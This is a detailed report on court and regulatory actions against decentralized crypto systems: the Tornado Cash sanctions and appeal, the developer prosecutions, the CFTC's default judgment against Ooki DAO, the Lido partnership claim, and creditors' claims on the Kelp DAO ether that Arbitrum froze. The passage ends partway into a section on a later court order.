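In its notice, OFAC (2022) named Tornado Cash as an entity and listed its website, tornado.cash, and a series of Ethereum addresses. These included 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable, and a donation address. On November 8, OFAC replaced the listing with one that covered 53 addresses and added a second ground, support for the North Korean government.

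OFAC let people apply for a license to recover money from the pools and said anyone could still copy and study the code. It had less control over who received money from the pools, because nobody can refuse a transfer on Ethereum. Soon after the listing, someone sent small amounts through Tornado Cash to celebrities' addresses, which arguably put the celebrities in breach of the law through no action of their own. OFAC said it would not make such cases a priority.

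### The Treasury's case and the first ruling

Six users sued the Treasury in a federal court in Texas in September 2022, in a case funded by the crypto exchange Coinbase. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. Another had found that someone had linked his crypto activity to his home address. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign person, that the immutable pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The Treasury had to win on all three points.

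In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (W.D. Tex. 2023), Judge Robert Pitman set out the government's view that Tornado Cash was an organization running a mixing service. Its developers had launched the service and created the DAO, which approved and deployed new contracts. Some contracts were immutable, but Tornado Cash kept releasing new ones, and older ones fell out of use. The government also argued that relayers were more than a minor extra, since 84 percent of transactions used them. On this view, each pool was one product of an organization that was still operating and collecting fees.

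Pitman ruled for the Treasury on August 17, 2023. He found that the DAO and the people behind it formed an entity that OFAC could list. He relied on OFAC's regulations, which count "contracts of any nature whatsoever" as property, and treated a smart contract as a unilateral contract, in which one side makes a promise and others accept it by doing something, such as returning a lost dog for a reward or putting money in a vending machine. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the users had compared smart contracts to vending machines, and that Pitman thought smart contracts still qualified even if they could not be changed and ran without human involvement. He found that Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they brought it fees through the relayers.

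The vending machine is a good comparison up to a point, because a machine can sell drinks while its owner is asleep and nobody doubts that the owner made the sale. Pitman also deferred to the Treasury, asking only whether its reading was "not plainly inconsistent" with its own regulations, as quoted by BNN Bloomberg.

### The appeal

The users appealed, and on November 26, 2024 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit unanimously reversed the ruling. By then the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires courts to determine the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's permissible reading.

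Judge Don Willett started with the word "property", which the 1977 act does not define. Dictionaries of the period, earlier Supreme Court cases and the Treasury's own brief all tied property to ownership. Willett wrote that ownership need not be total but requires at least some control, and that the right to exclude others is an essential part of it. Nobody can exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools. The developers could not shut out North Korea, and the sanctions had not done so either, because the pools still paid anyone with a valid note. Willett concluded that the pools could not be owned, so OFAC could not block them.

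That would have settled the case, but Willett went on to test the pools against OFAC's regulations, which list dozens of kinds of property, from bank deposits to warehouse receipts. All of these can be owned, so he read the broader items, such as "any other property", as also covering only things that can be owned. The Treasury compared the pools to patents, which are intangible and bring their holders income. Willett replied that patents have owners, and that the fees came from the relayer registry, a separate contract that can be changed. The government also had not shown that any foreign national had locked up TORN to receive those fees.

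Willett rejected the idea that the pools were contracts, since a contract needs at least two parties. The operator of a mutable smart contract can make an offer that a user accepts by sending money, but with an immutable one there is "just software code" on the other side. The owner of a vending machine can restock it, move it or unplug it, and no one can do that to the pools. Even if the developers had once made an offer to the public, he wrote, they withdrew it when they gave up control. This is probably the weakest step in the opinion, because giving up the power to cancel an offer does not obviously cancel it. But the Treasury would still have had trouble identifying who was bound by the contract if a pool failed to pay.

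Finally, the Treasury argued that the pools were services, which it defined as useful acts performed for someone else, usually for a fee. Willett held that a service involves human effort and that the pools were tools for providing one, adding that a person who owns the right to a lawyer's services does not own the lawyer.

The ruling is limited closely to the pools. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the contracts. He suggested that mutable smart contracts could be property because their operators can disconnect them. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, conclude that such contracts may remain within OFAC's reach, which would presumably include any contract that still has an upgrade key. The ether in the pools is also plainly property. The Lazarus Group had been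 on the sanctions list since 2019, so Americans already had to freeze any of its ether they held, but no one can tell which ether in a pool belongs to it.

Willett acknowledged that the government had good reason to worry about technology that nobody controls, and he invited Congress to update the 1977 act. The judges also took the pools' continued operation as a sign that the listing did not really block anything, which is true of the code but much less true of the people and companies around it.

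### The delisting

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and the government notified the Texas court in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2025). The Treasury said it had chosen to remove the name after reviewing the legal and policy questions, and argued that the case was moot. The users still wanted a judgment because the Treasury could reverse a voluntary removal. At the end of April, the judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*. A similar challenge by Coin Center, a crypto policy group, ended in July 2025 without a ruling on appeal, so no other appeals court has said whether it agrees with the Fifth Circuit.

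### What the listing did to the mixer

Companies that had never held the mixer's money reacted within days. Brownworth and colleagues found that the main Tornado Cash websites went down and that some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts, but restored a read-only copy of the code after OFAC clarified that publishing it was legal. Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, froze the USDC held at the listed addresses. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many digital wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the contracts. The pools still worked for anyone who ran a copy of the website and had another connection to Ethereum, but many ordinary users had neither.

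Brownworth and colleagues measured the sanctions' effect by comparing Ethereum activity before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. The listing seems to have come as a surprise, since the price of TORN reached a local peak the day before and its total value fell by about 60 percent within days. Weekly transactions with the pools fell by 72 percent on average.

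| Weekly average | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 |

The study does not compare Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that escaped the sanctions, so it cannot fully separate their effect from that of the 2022 crash in crypto prices. But the drop came immediately after the announcement, which suggests that the sanctions caused it. The researchers also estimated the fall in transactions for each pool size and reported margins of error of practically zero. Their method produces such margins regardless of the data, so the estimates are less certain than they appear.

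After a rush of withdrawals, deposits slowly built up again, and every pool except the 100-ether one held more on average than before the listing. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the mixer remained usable. Their comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes the months when the pools were new and nearly empty, but they also report that balances came close to or passed their earlier peaks. The 100-ether pool, the best suited to large thefts, held about 4,300 ether less on average. People hiding small sums could still mix them with many other deposits, but a hacker with thousands of ether had fewer to hide among.

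*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which covers Ethereum and two other blockchains, found that activity had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the sanctions ended. That is a short time to look for a recovery, especially while prosecutors were still pursuing the developers.

### Filtering by the people who build blocks

A transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its record about every twelve seconds. Since September 2022, several firms have usually been involved in producing a block. Builders choose transactions and assemble blocks. Relays check the blocks and tell the proposer who built each one and how much it pays. The network picks the proposer at random from people who have locked up ether, and the proposer chooses a block without seeing its contents.

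Filtering started with the relays. *SoK* (2022), a survey of this market, found that over 90 percent of blocks passed through MEV-Boost, the software that connects proposers to relays. Flashbots, which ran a major relay, refused any block containing a transaction that violated the sanctions. A competitor, bloXroute, offered separate relays with and without a filter. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that relays that announced they would comply with the sanctions at first supplied more than 80 percent of the blocks made by builders. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) puts the share at 79 percent of all Ethereum blocks at one point. These figures reflect the relays' stated policies, and every relay that promised to comply still let some sanctioned transactions through, though far fewer than the others did.

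Even strict filtering mostly delays transactions. If a share *f* of blocks excludes a transaction and the rest accept it, the transaction waits for 1/(1 − *f*) blocks on average. With 79 percent of blocks filtered, the average wait is nearly five blocks, or just under a minute instead of twelve seconds. Earlier research that Brownworth and colleagues cite measured the actual delays in seconds.

Brownworth and colleagues found that roughly one block in a hundred contained Tornado Cash transactions. That share rose between September 2022 and December 2023, so builders as a whole did not shut the mixer out, but the number willing to include its transactions fell sharply. Toward the end of August 2023, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including them. After that, a single firm, Titan Builder, handled nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders included.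 With 89 percent of blocks excluding them, these transactions would wait an average of about nine blocks, or less than two minutes, but the wait would have risen steeply if Titan had also stopped including them.

The researchers connect the change to Pitman's ruling of August 17. After the ruling, the weekly share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell by 0.18 percentage points relative to the existing trend, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Excluding Titan and a smaller firm, Faith Builder, the fall was a much clearer 0.79 points. The listing had already been in force for a year, so the ruling created no new duty, but it showed builders that a court considered the listing lawful. Charges against two of the mixer's founders, which prosecutors in New York announced the following week (Egan, Evangelista and Fisch, 2023), may also have frightened builders, and the researchers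 could not separate the effects of the two events.

Proposers hardly reacted. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by two of the same researchers, examines the ten largest. Some never accepted a block with a Tornado Cash transaction, while the two biggest, which together had about 40 percent of blocks, accepted them regularly. None changed its approach. Blocks with these transactions paid fees 15 to 23 percent lower, and the article infers that large proposers allowed them on principle. Indifference would explain much of this just as well, because a proposer who takes the best offer without checking its contents will sometimes accept such a block.

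The other computers on the network could have excluded the mixer entirely by rejecting any block that contained its transactions, but Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do so. By March 2026, *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026) found transactions with sanctioned addresses too rare to study. Builders still decide what to leave out, and an Ethereum upgrade planned for the second half of 2026 was to make their role part of the system. A future sanctions listing, or a court order against the few largest builders, could therefore slow another program in the same way.

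### The developers

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in the Netherlands, two days after the listing. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible for what the pools did with criminals' money because the program worked exactly as he and his colleagues had designed it. They rejected his argument that he could not stop it, reasoning that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, treated the same lack of control as the reason the pools fell outside sanctions law. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention with an electronic monitor to prepare his appeal.

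Prosecutors have had an easier time with mixers that somebody visibly runs. Roman Sterlingov was convicted of operating Bitcoin Fog, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the verdict in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. A central question in his case was whether the forensic evidence reliably linked him to the service. Roman Storm's role in Tornado Cash was publicly known, so his case depended on whether what he did was a crime.

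US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, run an illegal money transmitting business and violate sanctions. Semenov was still at large when Storm went to trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders could control, including the website, the relayer registry and their decision to keep operating after they learned that thieves were using the mixer. In April 2022 the founders had added a filter that stopped sanctioned addresses from using the website, but anyone could avoid it by sending transactions directly to the pools. Storm's lawyers argued that he had written lawful privacy software and never held anyone's money. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled before the trial that a business can transmit money without controlling it.

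On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two charges. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that he broke the law by failing to register the business, so the conviction concerned moving money that he knew came from crime.

Storm asked Failla to overturn the verdict for lack of evidence. At a hearing in April 2026, prosecutors replied that he had profited from money laundering, and Failla indicated that she might not rule soon (yyctrader, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). The government also wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges. Failla postponed the retrial to April 26, 2027, because his motion was still pending (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

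As part of the sanctions charge, prosecutors claim that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after it was listed in August 2022, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The Fifth Circuit's ruling weakens that claim where the pools are concerned, but it does not bind a court in New York. Prosecutors also accuse Storm of serving the Lazarus Group, whose listing nobody has overturned.

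## Ooki DAO: suing an organisation of token holders

Tornado Cash's developers gave up the keys to their pools, but the founders of bZx, another program on Ethereum, handed working keys to a DAO in August 2021. Holders of a digital token could therefore still change or pause the program by voting. A year later, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar markets in the United States, sued the DAO. It won in June 2023 after nobody came to court to defend the DAO.

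### How bZx became Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZx through a company called bZeroX from June 2019. Users bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. To bet that ether would rise against DAI, a token worth about a dollar, a trader deposited collateral in a smart contract. The contract borrowed DAI from a pool that other users had funded, swapped it for ether and sent the trader a token representing the position. If the bet lost too much, the contract sold the collateral. The company collected roughly $550,000 in fees in just over two years.

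US law generally allows firms to offer such trades to ordinary customers only on a registered exchange. A firm that takes the orders and the collateral must also register and check who its customers are. bZeroX did not register or check its customers' identities, and its website advertised that there was "no need for any verification".

bZeroX's administrator keys let it rewrite the contracts, stop trading and direct the money the contracts held. In February 2020, after outsiders twice manipulated the protocol and customers lost money, the company used the keys to halt trading and withdrawals while it repaired the code.

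Before the handover, one of the founders told users on a call that a DAO would make bZx "future-proof". The founder said that if regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC quoted the call in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) and argued that the founders believed they had found a way to break the law without consequences.

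The protocol otherwise worked much as before, offering the same trades and charging the same kinds of fees, which now went into a treasury the DAO controlled. Token holders discussed proposals on an online forum, tested support with a non-binding "snapshot" vote and then held a binding vote on the blockchain. Individuals the DAO had authorised carried out the result. In December 2021 the holders voted to rename the group Ooki DAO.

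Someone with a developer's private key could also move the protocol's money without a vote. DefiLlama's *Ooki (OOKI)*, a page on a site that tracks money held in smart contracts, records that on November 5, 2021 a hacker emailed a bZx developer an infected Word document. The hacker stole a private key and used it to drain $55 million from the protocol on two other blockchains, Polygon and BSC, emptying much of it. The theft came ten weeks after the founders had supposedly given everything to the community.

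### Voters as members

On September 22, 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO (CFTC, 2022). The DAO had never registered as a company, so the agency treated it as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a separate legal body. Federal commodities law counts an association as a "person" that can break the law. According to the CFTC, anyone who had voted with Ooki tokens was a member.

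The settlement made Bean and Kistner liable for bZeroX's violations because they had controlled the company and, under this theory, for the DAO's later violations because they had voted in it.

Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, objected to the CFTC's second ground. Mersinger agreed that a DAO had to obey the law, but argued that Congress had not made people liable merely for belonging to an association that broke it. The CFTC had borrowed that rule from state law, citing two contract disputes and a case about a broken leg. In Mersinger's example, two people hold the same tokens during a single vote on an unrelated matter, and only the one who votes becomes liable for everything the DAO does wrong. People who wanted the DAO to start obeying the law would therefore risk liability by voting for it to do so.

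Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the DAO, since they had set it up to run an illegal business and had kept promoting it. That seems a better basis for punishing them, because it depends on what they knew and did. It would be harder to use against an anonymous holder who had voted once, which Mersinger would probably consider an advantage. She also wanted the CFTC to consult the public before deciding who belongs to a DAO.

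### Service by chat box and forum

Ooki DAO had no postal address and no officers who could accept court papers. So a CFTC paralegal posted the complaint on the DAO's discussion forum and submitted it through the help chat box on its website, according to CoinDesk's *The CFTC Served Ooki DAO Papers by Posting Them* (2022). The chat box gave automated replies, as Blockworks reported in *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules*. Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco approved this method of service in October 2022.

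Four outside groups then asked him to reconsider. LeXpunK, a collective of lawyers and developers, and the DeFi Education Fund campaign for decentralized finance, while Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz are investment firms with large crypto holdings. Paradigm's policy director, Justin Slaughter, compared the CFTC's method to throwing a subpoena into the middle of Union Square, which might get people talking without reaching the right person. Schwartz (2022) also quotes a law professor, J.W. Verret, who suspected that the CFTC chose the chatbot because it hoped nobody would answer.

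The groups' broadest argument was that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick answered in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, and could now sue Ooki DAO, as an organization, for using the same keys. He limited this reasoning to the facts of the case. It would be hard to apply to Tornado Cash's pools, which have no such keys.

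He then applied California's definition of an unincorporated association, which requires at least two people joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The groups argued that people casting different votes at different times had not consented to anything together. Orrick replied that they only had to consent to joining, and that anyone who didn't want a say could sell their tokens. Andreessen Horowitz cited decisions holding that street gangs are not associations because they have no lawful purpose, but Orrick saw little resemblance, since a trading platform can be run legally. California also asks whether fairness requires treating the group as a legal entity. Orrick thought it did, because the protocol was allegedly operating in violation of federal law and "someone must be responsible".

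He also suggested that people who never voted were members, because the only apparent reason to hold a token was to be able to vote. This removes the unfairness in Mersinger's example only by making the holder who ignored the vote a member too. Orrick was deciding only whether the CFTC could sue and serve the DAO, so he did not have to say what any holder might owe.

#### Why the notice was good enough

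California lets a plaintiff serve an association without officers by delivering the papers to a member and mailing a copy to the association's last known address. Ooki DAO had no address, so Orrick used a fallback rule that permits any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice. He relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2002 decision on serving papers by email, in which the gambling business had made itself reachable only that way. Ooki DAO likewise gave the public no obvious way to contact it except through its website.

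He thought the notice would work mainly because of the forum. Holders discussed proposals there before voting, so at least some of them read it. After the paralegal's post, members discussed the lawsuit on the forum and on Twitter and held a snapshot vote on how to respond. The name "service by chatbot" is therefore slightly misleading, as the chat box alone would have been much weaker notice. Lawyers also used a forum post to serve Arbitrum DAO in 2026.

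At a hearing on December 7, the CFTC disclosed that Bean and Kistner held Ooki tokens and lived in the United States. Orrick had not known this, and he ordered the agency to serve both men in *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The CFTC did so within days, and on December 20 Orrick ruled that it had properly served the DAO. He described serving the two men as a precaution, but it makes the case a less useful precedent for a plaintiff who cannot identify any members.

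### A judgment without a defendant

The outside groups had warned that the lawsuit would end in a default judgment because no defendant would appear. Orrick was unconvinced and wrote that the DAO's absence would be a "strategic decision". No one appeared for the DAO, and the court entered a default judgment. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, gave the likely reason, which is that anyone who appeared would identify themselves as a member and might be held liable for the DAO's actions.

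The DAO could have paid a lawyer from its treasury, but that needed a vote, and the CFTC said that voting made someone a member. Schwartz reported in late October 2022 that a binding vote on funding a defense had so far received two votes, both in favor. Orrick was right that the DAO knew about the case, but under the CFTC's theory each individual also had a good reason to keep quiet.

Before granting the default judgment on June 8, 2023, Orrick asked the CFTC to show that the court had jurisdiction over the DAO. He accepted that it did because holders had voted from inside the United States and the founders had promoted the protocol there. In *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), he held that the DAO was a "person" under commodities law and had broken that law in three ways. He imposed a penalty of $214,514 for each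 violation, or $643,542 in total.

The CFTC's enforcement director called the judgment a precedent and a "wake-up call" (CFTC, 2023). But its weight is limited because a court deciding a default judgment takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true. Orrick heard some opposition on the law from the outside groups, but nobody tested the evidence.

#### What the order required

In *Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Orrick permanently barred Ooki DAO from offering unregistered leveraged trades, trading commodities for itself or others, and registering with the CFTC. He also ordered it to take down any webpages through which it offered the trades in the United States, including those at ooki.com, and to ask its web host or domain registrar to remove them.

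The takedown order also applied to web hosts and domain registrars that were not in the case. Any that operated in the United States and learned of the order had to remove the pages under their control, keep the related documents and tell the CFTC about other Ooki sites. The outside groups opposed taking down the website, but Orrick decided that the complaint had given the DAO fair warning of it and that removal "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". He did not explain how the order could bind a host that had merely continued to provide a service, which the Seventh Circuit had refused to treat as active concert in *Blockowicz*. A host that challenged the order on that ground would have had a reasonable argument, but probably little reason to fight over one customer's website.

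The judgment did not specifically order anyone to use the administrator keys, although Orrick had found that the token holders controlled them and bZeroX had used them to stop trading in 2020. The general ban arguably required the DAO to pause the contracts, but the DAO could act only through votes, and the court had no list of voters. Their settlement barred Bean and Kistner, the only two holders the court could identify, from taking further part in the DAO, and their lawyer told the court that they were not allowed to vote.

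### What stopped and what stayed on the blockchain

The DAO changed its website in response to the lawsuit before Orrick had ruled on anything except the first request for service. According to Schwartz, it blocked visitors from the United States in mid-October 2022. Like the filter on Tornado Cash's website, such a block would not normally stop people from using the contracts directly.

The contracts remained on the blockchain after the judgment. DefiLlama lists the protocol as deprecated (no longer in regular use) and records its daily balances up to June 11, 2025, two years after the judgment. An undated snapshot shows $27,516 left in the contracts across five blockchains, most of it on Ethereum, and no outstanding loans. Every leveraged position depended on borrowed money, so trading had evidently stopped by then.

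The court order probably contributed to this decline, but it is hard to say how much. The protocol held about $1 billion at its peak in April 2021, before the founders handed it over. The November 2021 theft and the crash in crypto prices the following year would have driven users away even without a lawsuit. By the time of the snapshot, the tokens in circulation were worth about $100,000, less than a sixth of the penalty.

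The CFTC also had to find a way to collect the money. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* notes that tokens are difficult to connect to real people, and calls collection the real test of whether a DAO can be "enforcement proof". The same DefiLlama snapshot shows nothing in the treasury. Orrick had earlier doubted that the CFTC could make individual holders pay a judgment against the DAO, and the judgment did not order any of them to pay.

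### Lido: investors as possible partners

Private plaintiffs instead looked for members who could pay. People who had lost money in the 2021 bZx hack sued for negligence, and in March 2023 a federal court in San Diego allowed them to argue that the DAO was a general partnership. The law firm Proskauer connects this case with the Ooki judgment. A general partnership can arise whenever people run a business together for profit, even if they never sign anything, and each partner can be liable for all of its debts.

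Andrew Samuels used the same theory against Lido DAO, which runs a service that lets people earn rewards for helping to secure Ethereum. He bought Lido's LDO tokens on the open market, sold them at a loss about a month later and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) lists the four investment firms he also sued, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Those two firms had filed briefs in 2022 arguing that the CFTC could not sue Ooki DAO.

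Lido DAO did not respond. Dolphin CL, LLC asked the court to dismiss the case on its behalf, which gave the DAO a defense without requiring a token holder to come forward. On November 18, 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged a partnership under California law. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), he relied mainly on the claim that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in governing the DAO. He let the case continue against three of the investors and dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures.

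Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said that under the ruling even posting in a forum could make someone liable for other members' actions, DL News reported. His employer was a defendant, and the allegations against the big investors went well beyond a forum post. But the ruling left it unclear how much a smaller holder could do without becoming a partner. Chhabria decided only whether the claims could go forward, so Samuels still had to prove them.

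Lido's investors are easier for a court to act against than Ooki's anonymous voters. They have offices, lawyers and money, and a judge could hold them in contempt. If a court found them to be partners, it might also be able to order them to vote for a software change, which would work only if they had enough tokens to win.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys a token could become responsible for debts the DAO already had, and suggests forming a company or a limited liability partnership. Either would protect members' own money and would normally give the DAO a registered agent to accept court papers, so a plaintiff would no longer need to serve them through a chat box.

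## Arbitrum: court claims on funds that a security council froze

Ooki DAO's contracts had working keys, but the court could not find anyone it could order to use them. Arbitrum, a much larger blockchain network also governed by a DAO, has a security council of twelve publicly listed members who can rewrite its core software within hours. In April 2026, the council used that power to take about $71 million in ether from a thief. Less than two weeks later, people with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the ether.

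### What the council can do

Arbitrum One, the network's main blockchain, processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum but depends on it. Contracts on Ethereum hold the money that people move to Arbitrum and pass messages to Arbitrum. Holders of the ARB token govern the network through Arbitrum DAO, voting themselves or assigning their votes to delegates. The Arbitrum Foundation, a Cayman Islands entity, handles the DAO's legal business, and the American company Offchain Labs develops the software.

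A proposal to change the core contracts takes about 49 days. Goverland (2026), a site that tracks DAO votes, lists two weeks of discussion and non-binding voting, a three-day pause, a 14-day binding vote and about 18 days of waiting before the change takes effect. The wait gives users who dislike a change time to withdraw their money.

The council can skip all of this if nine of its members sign. The DAO's constitution allows immediate action only in a security emergency, such as a critical flaw that threatens the network, and requires a public report afterward. Token holders elect the members and can vote to take this power away. The constitution is much less clear about money stolen elsewhere and then moved to Arbitrum.

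### The Kelp theft and the forced transfer

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have locked up to earn rewards. Software called a bridge moves rsETH between blockchains. On April 18, 2026, an attacker exploited the part of the bridge that checks whether messages between blockchains are genuine, and took about $293 million in rsETH.

The attacker then used rsETH as collateral on Aave, a lending program, to borrow ordinary ether. The theft had left that rsETH unbacked by ether, so Aave's lenders faced losses of $124 million to $230 million, according to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. Investigators and others publicly blamed the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers who had also used Tornado Cash.

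One address on Arbitrum held 30,766 of the stolen ether, and the council moved it late on April 20. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on April 21, but that date is presumably a day late, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on April 21.

The council did not have the thief's private key, so it temporarily altered the Inbox, the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The altered version could name any address as a message's sender. The council used it to send a message in the thief's name, transferring the ether to an address ending in 0DA0, and then restored the original Inbox. All of this happened within one Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the altered version.

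Nobody is known to hold a key to the 0DA0 address either, so moving the ether out requires another forced transfer. The council left that decision to a DAO vote.

Most delegates who commented on the forum were pleased, but several asked for written limits on the council's power. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that no technical limit confined this power to stolen funds. Another delegate asked whether the authorities had to request a freeze. The Block reported that the council had acted with input from law enforcement. That makes the decision easier to defend, but it doesn't explain what the council would do if a government asked it to freeze something more contentious.

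### Creditors of North Korea

On April 25, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, proposed sending the ether to a recovery effort called DeFi United. (AIP stands for Arbitrum Improvement Proposal.) Other crypto projects had already offered money. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* put the total raised at more than 137,700 ether, or nearly $327 million, although part of it depended on the release of the frozen funds.

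On the evening of May 1, while the DAO's non-binding vote was still open, the lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a message to the DAO in the proposal's forum thread. It contained a restraining notice forbidding the DAO to move the ether. Gerstein's firm had earlier represented the customers who sued over the bZx hack.

His clients held three judgments against North Korea. The oldest, from 2010, concerned its support for a 1972 attack on an Israeli airport, in which many of the dead were pilgrims from Puerto Rico. Han Kim and Yong Kim won theirs in 2015. They are relatives of a South Korean minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed, DL News reported. A 2016 judgment compensated victims of Hezbollah, to which North Korea had supplied weapons. The sums in the notice that Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP* posted add up to about $877 million before interest. Law360's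 *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025) gives $696 million for the creditors who opposed Aave in court.

A restraining notice is a New York procedure for collecting a judgment, and it is also available in federal courts there. The creditor's lawyer can issue one without first proving to a judge that the debtor owns the property. The recipient must leave the property alone, normally for up to a year, and disobeying is contempt of court. A notice binds someone other than the debtor only if they owe the debtor money or have property in their "possession or custody" that belongs at least partly to the debtor. If a creditor names specific property that belongs to someone else, the creditor is liable to the owner for losses the restraint causes.

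The court approved the method of service in advance. According to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*, Gerstein was to post the notice on the forum and mail copies to the legal entities behind the DAO, the council's members and large holders of ARB. This was much better notice than the CFTC first gave Ooki DAO, because several of these recipients were known by name, could be reached by mail and had something to lose.

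### Who owned the ether

The creditors argued that the frozen ether was North Korean property because the Lazarus Group is an arm of the state. index.vn reports that they relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The first usually protects a foreign state's property from creditors but makes exceptions for terrorism. The second lets victims collect from a terrorist state's blocked assets, but only for compensatory damages. The three judgments include about $146 million in compensatory damages, twice the value of the ether.

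Aave LLC, an American company linked to the lending program, asked the court on May 4 to cancel the notice. It argued that a thief does not own what he steals, so the ether still belonged to the users who had lost it. It also said the creditors had only "internet-post hearsay opinions" to connect the theft to North Korea. If the judge kept the notice in place, Aave wanted the creditors to post a bond of at least $300 million. That was more than four times the value of the ether, but Aave claimed the freeze was delaying the wider recovery.

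One delegate had already made the ownership argument to Gerstein in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, adding that the notice would make one set of victims pay for North Korea's debt to another. The ownership argument is probably Aave's best. The creditors who won the 2010 judgment had faced a similar problem when they tried to collect from wire transfers that New York banks had blocked under sanctions. In 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New York, held that a blocked transfer counted as North Korea's property only if North Korea or one of its agencies had sent it directly to the bank holding it.

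The question is slightly harder because the attacker stole the rsETH but got the ether from Aave as a loan against bad collateral. Someone who obtains property by fraud, unlike a thief, can acquire a title that lasts until the victim cancels it. But a creditor generally gets no better right to property than the debtor had, so Aave's lenders could still argue that they were entitled to cancel the loan and take the ether back.

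The creditors also told the court that judges had held DAOs to be general partnerships, which Aave called "flatly false". Aave was right about the Lido and bZx cases, where the judges had only allowed plaintiffs to pursue that theory.

### Judge Garnett's order

If the DAO voted to release the ether and the court later upheld the notice, anyone who had helped might be in contempt. Bankless warned of unlimited personal liability for members. Aave Labs had promised to cover certain people's legal losses, but delegates complained that the promise did not protect them as it did the Foundation and the council. One delegate abstained from the non-binding vote because of the legal risk.

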